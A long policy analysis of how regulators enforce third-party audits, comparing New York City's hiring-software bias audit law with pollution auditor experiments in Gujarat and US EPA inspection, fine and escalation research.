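A basic search need not take much staff time. At the pace of the students in the *Null Compliance* study, one person could check the 391 employers on their list in about 200 hours, or five working weeks. Unlike the students, DCWP could then ask an employer with no audit what software it uses and, if necessary, subpoena the information. These inquiries would take much longer than the search, but the agency could start with a small random sample.

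### The agency in 2026

The Comptroller published the audit just as DCWP was about to change leadership. In December 2025, Mayor-elect Zohran Mamdani chose Samuel Levine, a former director of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the agency. Streetsblog New York City's *Mamdani Appoints Pro-Labor Lawyer to Run Worker Protection Agency* (2025) quotes Levine as wanting workers who are "getting ripped off" to know they can call 311 and talk to DCWP. The audit had just found, however, that most 311 calls about hiring software did not get through to the agency.

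Money became less of an obstacle during 2026, at least on paper. In March Levine reported a preliminary budget of $74.7 million and 484 authorized posts for the coming financial year. In late May, in a second *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he reported $78.5 million and 561 posts, the most DCWP has ever had. The plan adds 181 posts by the 2029 financial year. However, only 409 people were working there in May, and Levine intended the first 77 new posts for carrying out major new laws. He did not earmark any for Local Law 144.

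DCWP has also gained some of the technical capacity that Mayuga said it lacked. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that a new data research division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash. The NYC Mayor's Office announced the settlement in September (*Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026). The division plans to use data analysis in more wage and hour cases. The same skills could help DCWP check bias audits, though it does not appear to have announced any plan to use the division for this.

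Levine's two testimonies list cases about delivery workers' pay, fast-food schedules, freelancers' fees, misleading advertising and illegal charges by employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. As of early December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began, no penalty or settlement under the law appears to have been publicly reported. DCWP may have sent warnings or resolved cases privately, since the auditors described enforcement actions as rare rather than non-existent. But a private warning does little to make other employers expect enforcement.

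The agency's priorities may be part of the explanation. According to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), the mayor's first orders directed it towards hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Levine told the Council that in workers' rights cases DCWP prioritizes recovering money for workers. The agency can calculate and return what an underpaid delivery worker is owed, but it is hard to tell whether an applicant screened with unaudited software lost a job as a result.

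Levine is also sceptical of disclosure. In an April speech at Berkeley, *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), he rejected the idea that "the solution to vast power asymmetries is more disclosure". He preferred clear rules backed by vigorous enforcement, and his main example was the city's minimum pay rate for delivery workers, which applies whatever an app's algorithm decides. He accepted that transparency and algorithmic accountability could be "part of the toolkit". Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it is closer to disclosure than to the clear rules he favours.

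Enforcement of Local Law 144 may yet increase. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and advised them to list their automated hiring tools. DLA Piper had suggested in January that employers might face more frequent investigations under the law. Both firms advise companies on compliance, and no public case under the law has yet confirmed their forecasts.

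intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes a City Council bill, introduced in May and still in committee, that would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP. The office would run an online portal for complaints about uses of AI that break consumer protection laws. The portal would be easier to find than the right operator at 311, but someone would still have to notice the violation, and complaints about hiring may not count as consumer protection complaints.

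## Pollution auditors and inspectors in Gujarat, India

Local Law 144 lets employers choose and pay the auditors who examine their hiring software. Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, once hired their pollution auditors the same way. Between 2009 and 2011, four economists ran two randomized experiments with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB). One experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, and the other doubled how often GPCB inspected factories. The experiments ran at the same time and covered many of the same factories, so their results are easier to compare than those of most enforcement studies.

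### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) was responsible for about 20,000 plants. In 1996, to remedy weak inspections, the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to both the plant and GPCB. The plant hired and paid the auditor.

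On paper, the safeguards were stricter than New York's. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and GPCB recertified them every two years. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. GPCB could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports and close plants that submitted no audit report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all considered the audits unreliable. GPCB gave the reports only a cursory review because it did not trust them. Industry had asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that GPCB did not follow up on them.

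The prices help explain the distrust. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then $480) for an audit, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

### A new way to choose, pay and check auditors

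The audit experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. Auditors were paid from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

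Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings to test whether the auditor had reported truthfully. They visited the plant unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the 20% rate but not which readings the colleges would check. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who made 15 visits had a 96% chance of at least one.

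In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the back-checks and paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare reported with measured pollution under both systems. These back-checks did not affect the auditors' pay, and GPCB did not receive the results.

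### Reported and measured pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, but back-checks found that only 41% did. Of the auditors' reported readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

The back-check readings did not cluster just below the legal limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if the clustering had an innocent cause, such as plants spending just enough on pollution control to stay legal, or the government setting a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

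Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the legal limits, but auditors reported that nearly 85% were. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but did not eliminate false reports. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

The evidence suggests that the new rules caused the improvement, rather than more honest auditors joining the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one.

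### Which plants cut their pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution also fell, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

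A plant can cut its pollution substantially and still exceed the legal limit. Among plants that discharged waste water without further treatment, biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A cut of 0.30 standard deviations would bring a plant with the average reading down to about 130, still more than four times the limit.

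The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all the reduction in pollution, and they were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported truthfully. GPCB threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases where it found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. About one plant in ten had lost its utilities at least once in the year before the study.

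The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had records of serious violations. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution.

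The new system did not persuade more plants to submit audits. Each year between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted none, even though GPCB could close them for it. Some had shut down or changed products, some disputed that the rule covered them, and others risked closure. GPCB had no definitive list of the plants that had to submit an audit, so it faced a version of New York's null compliance problem. The dirtiest plants under the old system also appeared especially likely to submit nothing.

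### Why the experiment cannot separate the reforms

Every plant under the new system had an auditor who was assigned to it, paid a fixed fee centrally and subject to back-checks. The experiment therefore shows what these changes did as a package, but not how much each contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to give useful estimates of their separate effects.

They also expected some parts to fail if used alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business even with back-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory costs would still have a reason to invent readings. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could keep the extra money, or take a bribe from the plant as well.

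The timing of the accuracy payments gives some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system declined during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began in 2010, with no such jump at plants under the old system. But the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors could earn the payments, so another change at the start of 2010 could have contributed to the jump.

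The evidence that back-checks helped by themselves is weaker. Late in the experiment, audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system if a college had recently back-checked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that those plants could be back-checked too. A government that copied only random assignment could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

### Twice as many inspections

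The inspection experiment covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit experiment. Before it began, GPCB inspected each plant an average of about 1.2 times a year, and around 40% of plants received fewer inspections than the rules prescribed. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with GPCB to double the inspection rate at half the plants. They assigned the extra inspections at random, so officials could not choose which plants received them.

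These plants complied only slightly more often. In a comparison in the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), their average pollution was only 0.02 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPCB seems to have treated the extra inspections as seriously as the others. The officials deciding on penalties did not know which plants had been assigned extra inspections. Duflo and colleagues found that GPCB's follow-up did not differ significantly between these plants and others with similar inspection results.

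The better explanation is that GPCB was already sending its inspectors to the plants it thought were dirtiest. Half the plants got less than one ordinary inspection a year, while those GPCB expected to be the worst could get ten. Many of the extra inspections went to plants GPCB had reason to leave alone, and the extra inspections turned up fewer extreme violators than the ordinary ones. Since GPCB kept its harshest penalties mainly for extreme violators, most of the extra visits probably gave plants little reason to clean up.

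The researchers built a model in which GPCB knows roughly how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. In simulations, the inspections GPCB chose to make reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 10% of plants are extreme violators, and inspections reduce pollution only at those plants. A hundred random inspections will reach about ten of them. If officials are right about 30% of the plants they suspect, a hundred targeted inspections will reach 30, three times as many, even though the officials are wrong about most of the plants they pick.

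The threefold figure depends on the model's assumptions about how GPCB chooses which plants to inspect, because the experiment did not include a randomized comparison of targeted and random inspections. Duflo and colleagues also concluded that GPCB had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Getting one plant to clean up could take several visits and severe penalties. The supplement describes a plant that GPCB inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close the following January. The plant installed pollution-control equipment, but GPCB inspected it twice more and ordered it to close again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and after a fourth inspection GPCB withdrew the closure order in June.

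The researchers also tested a much cheaper measure. Shortly before the final survey, they arranged for some plants to receive a letter reminding them of the pollution limits. The letter had no significant effect. The plants had little time to respond and probably knew about the limits already, so a letter might work better on a New York employer that has never heard of Local Law 144.

Extra random inspections therefore did little, while changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors substantially improved the reports and reduced water pollution. One likely reason is that truthful audits could give GPCB information it lacked about which plants were dirtiest. These results do not show that inspections are useless, because the plants that cleaned up after truthful audits did so under a regulator that already inspected factories and sometimes closed them.

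DCWP knows much less than GPCB about who is likely to be breaking the law, so its targeted inspections might do no better than random ones. A random sample would at least show DCWP which industries or vendors to target in later inspections.

### From the experiment to a statewide scheme

In 2015 GPCB adopted random assignment of auditors across Gujarat. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, software now assigns the auditors so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. Plants again pay for their audits, but the price is fixed, and a plant cannot offer more for a favourable report or switch to another auditor.

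Gujarat had some political advantages. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations, credits the state's history of court supervision and citizen activism, and the broad agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old system did not work. GPCB was also part of the research team from the start.

Later evidence on audit quality is less encouraging. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits government bodies, examined audit reports from 26 industrial sites for 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' chimney readings and those from GPCB inspections and automatic monitors. GPCB had not asked auditors about missing data, and the public could not see the audit reports.

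The mismatches may reflect daily changes in emissions rather than auditors inventing readings again, and CAG does not give the size or direction of the differences. Regular back-checks would help to distinguish false reports from ordinary variation, but J-PAL's description of the statewide scheme mentions only random assignment and the fixed cost. GPCB was also short of staff to review the reports. The state abolished 223 of GPCB's 728 posts in 2018, although the number of permits GPCB had issued had more than tripled since 2008.

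India has since made random assignment a national requirement through the Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules also bar auditors from examining plants in which they have a financial interest or to which they have sold other services. If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's prevails. The rules leave the audit fee, and how plants pay it, to government guidelines.

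### Could a regulator back-check a bias audit?

An engineer can check a pollution reading by taking another sample from the chimney, but a bias auditor usually works from records that the employer or its vendor has supplied. A second auditor with the same records will repeat any error in them.

Suppose a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. If the employer leaves 40 of the rejected women out of the file, every honest auditor who uses it will find that 30 of 60 women advanced, a rate of 50%, and calculate an incorrect ratio of 1.0.

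A useful back-check must therefore test the records as well as the arithmetic. For example, DCWP could ask the vendor for its own logs and compare the number of applicants with the number in the audit. It could also run test applications through the tool, though this would show how the tool treats invented applicants rather than real ones. Both checks would need cooperation or legal powers that an ordinary auditor does not have.

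Repeating the arithmetic would still be worthwhile, because many of New York's published audits contain impossible ratios. It also wouldn't take many checks, since Gerchick and colleagues found 44 audit reports in sixteen months, and Gujarat's 20% rate would have meant checking about nine of them.

Paying bias auditors for accuracy would be harder than paying pollution auditors for it. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and auditors and back-checkers used the same standard methods. But two honest bias auditors can disagree about how to treat applicants whose race is unknown, or whether to measure a tool at its median score or at the cut-off an employer uses. A regulator could reward auditors for counting records correctly, but it would have to settle these questions before it could reward them for reporting the right ratio.

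A truthful bias audit might not change employers' behavior much, because New York City's Local Law 144 has no penalty for a poor impact ratio. In Gujarat, by contrast, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because a truthful report could lead to closure. Some employers have already withheld their audits, so assigning stricter auditors could reduce the number published, unless the auditors also sent their reports to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, as Gujarat's auditors sent theirs to the state's pollution control board.

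### Proposals for independent AI auditors

Several recent proposals would make AI auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which concerns the developers of the most advanced models, recommends that an auditor's pay never depend on the audit's result. It also recommends moving towards payment methods that avoid direct financial dependence on the company, preferably before the audit industry grows much larger. It suggests other safeguards too, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies.

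*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says that a firm has a serious conflict of interest when it acts as both auditor and consultant. Several bias auditors in New York also sell advice. Banning firms from selling both services to the same client would remove that conflict, but the client could still choose its auditor and replace one who reported bad news.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. A company that reviews itself gets the lowest grade. An outside firm that the company pays ranks higher, and most third-party audits of algorithms fall into this group. For the highest grade, someone other than the company must appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable rights of access. Gujarat's experimental system came close to meeting these requirements. Its statewide scheme is harder to grade, because software chooses the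 auditor but the plant pays.

Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable, as in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms measured the same pollutants by the same methods. Advanced AI has far fewer qualified auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many AI experts own shares in the companies they might audit. A regulator that excluded everyone with a financial interest might have few people left to assign, and some of them might not understand the system well enough to examine it.

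An auditor may also need months to learn how a complex AI system works, and would have to start again after each reassignment. Duflo and colleagues saw the same problem for financial auditors, who must learn a client's books, and suggested assigning them for more than a year at a time. But a longer assignment gives the auditor and the client more time to become close, so back-checks would matter more.

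An independently paid auditor can still be given unreliable evidence, such as the wrong version of a model or a file that leaves out the women who were rejected. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades evidence separately from auditor independence and argues that even full access to a system's inner workings is not enough if nobody has verified that the material is genuine.

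The same protocol warns about audits in which AI software does the checking. Software built on the same model as the system under audit may have the same blind spots. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss a given fault only 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the figure is:

(0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 5.5%

A regulator using AI for back-checks would therefore need to know which model the first auditor used and who paid for the audit.

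## Inspections, fines and escalating scrutiny in US pollution law

In Gujarat, outside auditors measured each plant's pollution, but American water law requires large plants to measure their own and report the results monthly. Regulators inspect the plants to check the reports. Economists have used these records, and similar ones for air pollution, to study how plants respond to fines, predictable checks and penalties that rise with repeated violations.

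### Monthly reports from the polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets enforcement policy, and state agencies do most of the enforcement. Water pollution law requires each large plant to have a permit that limits its discharges, and the plant's monthly reports show whether it stayed within the limits. A regulator can therefore learn of a violation without a complaint or an inspection.

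Plants have a reason to report honestly even when the figures are bad. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, point out that a false report is a crime for which employees can go to jail, whereas the company pays the fine for excess pollution. They also checked whether reported pollution rose when an inspector was present, as it should have if plants otherwise understated it, and found no significant rise. The test would miss a plant that cleaned up just for the visit, and inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers before they started.

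During the study period, 1988 to 1996, regulators had to inspect each large plant at least once a year. Inspections ranged from a visual check that took less than a day to a visit of about 30 days that included independent sampling. The EPA could not choose plants purely at random, because a Supreme Court ruling required neutral criteria, such as location and the time since the last inspection.

Air regulators inspect plants regularly and learn of some violations from the plants themselves. The EPA bases its fines on the harm a violation could do and the money the plant saved by committing it, then adjusts the fines for the plant's record and ability to pay.

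### How one fine affected other mills

Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities. The mills committed 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the general effect on all mills in the state was a 64% reduction in the probability of a violation. Adding the fined mill's own extra response raised the reduction only to 67%, so other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one. The general effect shrank to about 27% in the second year.

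Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. A mill does not know how willing its regulator is to impose fines, so it watches what happens to its neighbours. A fine raises the mill's estimate of *p*, the probability of punishment, and a run of unpunished violations lowers it.

Suppose a state has ten mills, each with a 2% chance of a violation in any month. Without a fine, the state can expect 2.4 violations a year. If fining one mill cuts violations by two-thirds at all ten, it prevents 1.6 violations a year, but only 0.16 of those are at the fined mill, so an evaluation of that mill alone would miss nine-tenths of the fine's effect.

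Companies can respond to another company's fine only if they hear about it, and New York City appears to have announced no fines under its hiring-audit law. The city also could not count on an effect as large as two-thirds. Paper mills are few and large and probably follow their regulator closely, while many employers that use hiring software may never hear that the city fined another company.

The estimate also rests on few fines, all from eight of the 23 authorities. Regulators did not time these fines at random. If fines tended to follow unusually bad periods, violations might have fallen somewhat anyway.

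Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, either on the mills that received them or on others. There were only 44, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine did, and its effect faded quickly.

Shimshack and Ward later found that enforcement also led plants to cut pollution further below the legal limit. This can make sense for a plant whose discharges vary unpredictably, because a wider margin makes an accidental violation less likely.

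### Air monitors with a published calendar

The EPA also measures the air around cities and industrial areas. Many of its monitors for fine particles draw air through a filter that a technician has to collect. To save money, the EPA has let many sites sample only once every six days. A site on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA published the sampling dates in advance.

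Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air near these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Average pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. It should have been the same, because neither weather nor industrial activity should otherwise follow a six-day cycle.

The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been clean. It disappeared when a monitor closed permanently, and sites with daily monitoring showed no six-day pattern. These patterns are consistent with a deliberate response to the monitoring schedule.

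Local governments may have responded to the monitoring schedule too. The EPA uses the monitors to judge whole counties, and a county that fails can lose federal highway money and face stricter rules for its industry. On days with bad air, local governments sometimes issue warnings asking people to pollute less. Zou found they were 10% more likely to issue one on a day when the monitors were running.

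Newer data show a similar but less consistent pattern. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that from 2014 to 2020, pollution near sites that sampled every third day was about 9% higher when the monitors were off. Its results for the six-day schedule were inconclusive. At daily sites, pollution was about 4% higher when the monitors were off. A published calendar can't explain that gap, but state and local agencies can choose when to switch off a monitor for maintenance.

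The inspectors found no proof of deliberate evasion at any site, but they described a Texas company that received pollution readings from the state every five minutes and, according to a news report, used them to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access and withdrew it after an allegation of this kind.

If the EPA Office of Inspector General had counted the gap, 18% of the sites with dirtier air on unmonitored days would have failed the air standard instead of meeting it. The EPA agreed to stop sharing the calendar outside government agencies and their laboratories, and to use other pollution data to screen for suspicious sites.

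A yearly bias audit could have the same weakness. A vendor that knows which months of data the auditor will examine could adjust its software for those months and change it back afterwards. This is harder to do if an inspector can ask for records from any month.

### The enforcement pyramid

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite proposed the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their best-known example has six levels, and the regulator moves up only when a milder measure fails:

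1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil penalty
4. a criminal penalty
5. suspension of the company's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

They drew it as a pyramid because they expected regulators to do most of their work at the bottom. A company that starts to comply moves back down.

Persuasion comes first partly because talking to a manager costs much less than a court case, and the money saved can pay for action against companies that refuse to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that punishment could turn a cooperative company into a hostile one that hides information and complies only with the letter of the law.

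A regulator usually cannot tell in advance whether a company broke the law through ignorance, incompetence or calculation, but it can find out by moving up the pyramid. A company that did not know the rule may comply after a conversation. One that is weighing the cost of complying against the fines will probably ignore the conversation and face a penalty. An incompetent company may stay in violation however large the fine, and the regulator may eventually have to close it.

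A calculating company responds to persuasion only if it believes that refusing will lead to something worse. Regulators also need sanctions of intermediate severity. A regulator that can only close a factory will rarely do so over a late report, and the factory's managers know this.

Formal warnings may have done so little at the paper mills because, with 24 fines for 423 violations, a mill that received a warning had little reason to expect a fine next. But reminder letters in Gujarat also did little, even though the regulator there closed plants, so a credible threat may not always be enough to make warnings work.

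### Moving violators to a stricter group

The economist Winston Harrington modelled escalation mathematically in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain a puzzle in American pollution law. As *Regulatory Dealing* summarises it, the EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time.

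In Harrington's model, the regulator divides companies into two groups. It rarely inspects companies in the ordinary group and punishes their violations lightly. Companies in the target group face frequent inspections and heavier penalties. A company caught violating in the ordinary group moves to the target group, and it can return once an inspection finds it in compliance.

To see why this helps, suppose compliance costs $20,000 a year. An ordinary company has a 10% chance of being inspected each year. If the regulator finds a violation, it does not fine the company but moves it to the target group, where the chance of inspection is 50% and the fine for a violation is $30,000.

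The expected fine in the target group is $15,000 a year, so a company that looked only one year ahead would not comply in either group. It would eventually enter the target group and stay there, paying an average of $15,000 a year in fines.

A company that looks further ahead can do better. It can violate while it is in the ordinary group, comply once it is in the target group, and leave at the next inspection. It then spends this share of its years in the target group:

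0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6

Since it pays for compliance only in those years, its average cost is $20,000 ÷ 6, or about $3,300 a year. The fine in the target group is too small to justify compliance by itself, but it complies there because doing so can also get it out of that group.

The regulator inspects this company in about 17% of years on average. If it inspected every company at that rate and kept the $30,000 fine, the expected fine would be $5,000 and nobody would comply. With two groups, companies comply one year in six with the same number of inspections.

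That is still a violation in five years out of six. Companies will comply before anyone catches them only if they have another reason to, such as a large fine for a first violation or a target group so burdensome that they never want to enter it.

People may also respond less precisely than Harrington's model assumes. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved laboratory participants between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and Cason and Gangadharan could explain this by assuming that people make some mistakes.

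The puzzle has other possible solutions. *Regulatory Dealing* models a regulator that tolerates a company's violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. Shimshack and Ward's results suggest another, since a fine can be worth more than its effect on the company fined if it changes behaviour across a whole state.

### High-priority violators

The EPA classes a plant with an unresolved violation of air pollution law as a regular violator. Plants with especially serious or repeated violations can become high-priority violators (HPVs), a target group that faces more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing problems. A plant can leave this group only after resolving every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

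Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, give the example of a Texas oil refinery where workers closed a valve in 2011 that should have stayed open. A pipeline leaked, and the refinery became a high priority violator (HPV). The next year it had a small release similar to earlier ones, and the regulator fined it twice as much as before. After more releases, the refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and it left HPV status in 2013.

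Blundell and colleagues analysed records of 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. In an average quarter, regulators inspected 8.5% of the plants in compliance, 23% of the regular violators and 40% of the high-priority violators (HPVs). Average fines per quarter, counting plants that paid nothing, were $40, $610 and $8,050 for the three groups respectively. Some of the increase could reflect worse violations, so these averages alone do not show how much the regulators escalated.

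High priority violators (HPVs) made large investments in pollution control in 17.5% of quarters, compared with 4.9% for regular violators. In the quarter after an investment, 49% of the HPVs that had invested returned to compliance, 26% became regular violators and 25% remained HPVs.

The economists then built a model in which a plant invests when investing costs less than the inspections, fines and HPV status it expects to avoid. They could not observe these costs, so they looked for values that reproduced how often plants invested in each situation. For instance, if plants invest only when they expect to avoid large fines, investment must be expensive for them. The model allows costs to differ between plants.

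For the most common type of plant, about 44% of the total, an investment was as costly as a $450,000 fine. An inspection was as costly as a $37,400 fine, perhaps because a plant may have to stop a production line, and each quarter of HPV status added the equivalent of $5,600. At the average HPV inspection rate of 40%, inspections cost such a plant the equivalent of about $15,000 a quarter, nearly twice the average HPV fine. Some other types of plant found inspections beneficial.

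### What would happen without escalation

Blundell and colleagues used the model to simulate other ways of setting fines. In two of the simulations, regular violators and HPVs paid the same fine if they were in the same region and industry and had similar potential for harm, and plants lost nothing from HPV status itself. Regulators still inspected HPVs more often. The figures below are averages per plant per quarter.

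| Policy | Plants that are HPVs | Fine | Pollution damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating fines, as now | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Equal fines, same total | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Equal fines, same pollution | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| HPV fines doubled | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |
| Fines equal to the extra damage | 1.7% | $55,240 | $1.32 million |

Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its current level, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines.

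The first result is so large partly because the simulation holds total fines fixed, so each violator pays less on average as more plants break the law. With a third of plants out of compliance, the average violator pays only about $960 a quarter, far below the $8,050 that HPVs paid in the real data. Plants with expensive problems then have little reason to fix them.

Escalation makes a limited amount of punishment more effective. A plant whose problem is cheap to fix may fix it while its fines are low, and the regulator can save high fines for plants that would otherwise wait. But doubling the existing fines for high-priority violators (HPVs) reduces damage by only about 3%, so most of the benefit comes from having escalation at all.

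If imposing fines had no downside for regulators, they could charge each violator for the extra harm it does. Damage would fall by about 14%, but average fines would be 173 times as high. Regulators would struggle to impose such fines in practice. Shimshack and Ward (2019) note that sanctions expose regulators to pressure from communities, industry and politicians, and the EPA also faces legal caps on its penalties.

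These are estimates from a model, and nobody has observed the EPA abolishing escalation. The standard errors are large, at $1.19 million for the simulated damage of $4.04 million and 14 percentage points for the HPV share of 30.8%. The model also assumes plants correctly predict how regulators will treat them, and it leaves out how small improvements in day-to-day operations would change under a different policy. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figure of 164%.

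The same percentage would not apply to hiring audits either. A factory may need a costly investment to comply, while an employer can buy an audit or stop using the software. Escalation still makes sense if New York City can impose only a few heavy penalties, but the city must first find the violators. It has no list of employers that use covered software, whereas the EPA had records on nearly every plant in the industries that Blundell and colleagues studied.

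### Harms too grave for a warning

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black criticised the enforcement pyramid in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), arguing that some risks are too serious for a regulator to start with persuasion and escalate. If a chemical plant could explode, inspectors need to be able to close it on their first visit.

Braithwaite replies in *The Essence of Responsive Regulation* (2011) that starting at the bottom is a presumption, which a regulator can override for good reason. This answers the objection but makes the pyramid less useful as a guide, because someone still has to decide which violations are serious enough to justify starting higher. The EPA makes part of that decision in advance through its rules for HPVs. A plant that fails to obtain certain permits qualifies as an HPV even with a clean record, while other plants qualify because they violate repeatedly.

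Baldwin and Black also doubted that companies always respond to the regulator. A company may break the law because of its internal culture or pressure from competitors, and a slightly stronger warning will not change either. Moving back down the pyramid to milder measures can be difficult, because a company that has just paid a large penalty may no longer trust the regulator enough to cooperate.

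Regulators may also never move beyond the bottom of the pyramid because they lack money, legal powers or political support. New York City's "education-first approach" to its hiring-audit law carries that risk. If regulators often stop at the bottom, a design that depends on their willingness to escalate will often fail in practice, even though its defenders can fairly say that a regulator that only educates is not following the pyramid.

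American pollution enforcement shows that an agency can cut back its most severe levels of scrutiny and punishment. In 2014 the EPA narrowed the criteria for high-priority violator status and abolished a watch list of such violators that were slow to resolve their violations. In March 2025 an EPA memo told enforcement staff not to shut down any stage of energy production or power generation unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to human health or the law expressly required it. The EPA can still fine these facilities, but the threat of closure is much weaker than before.

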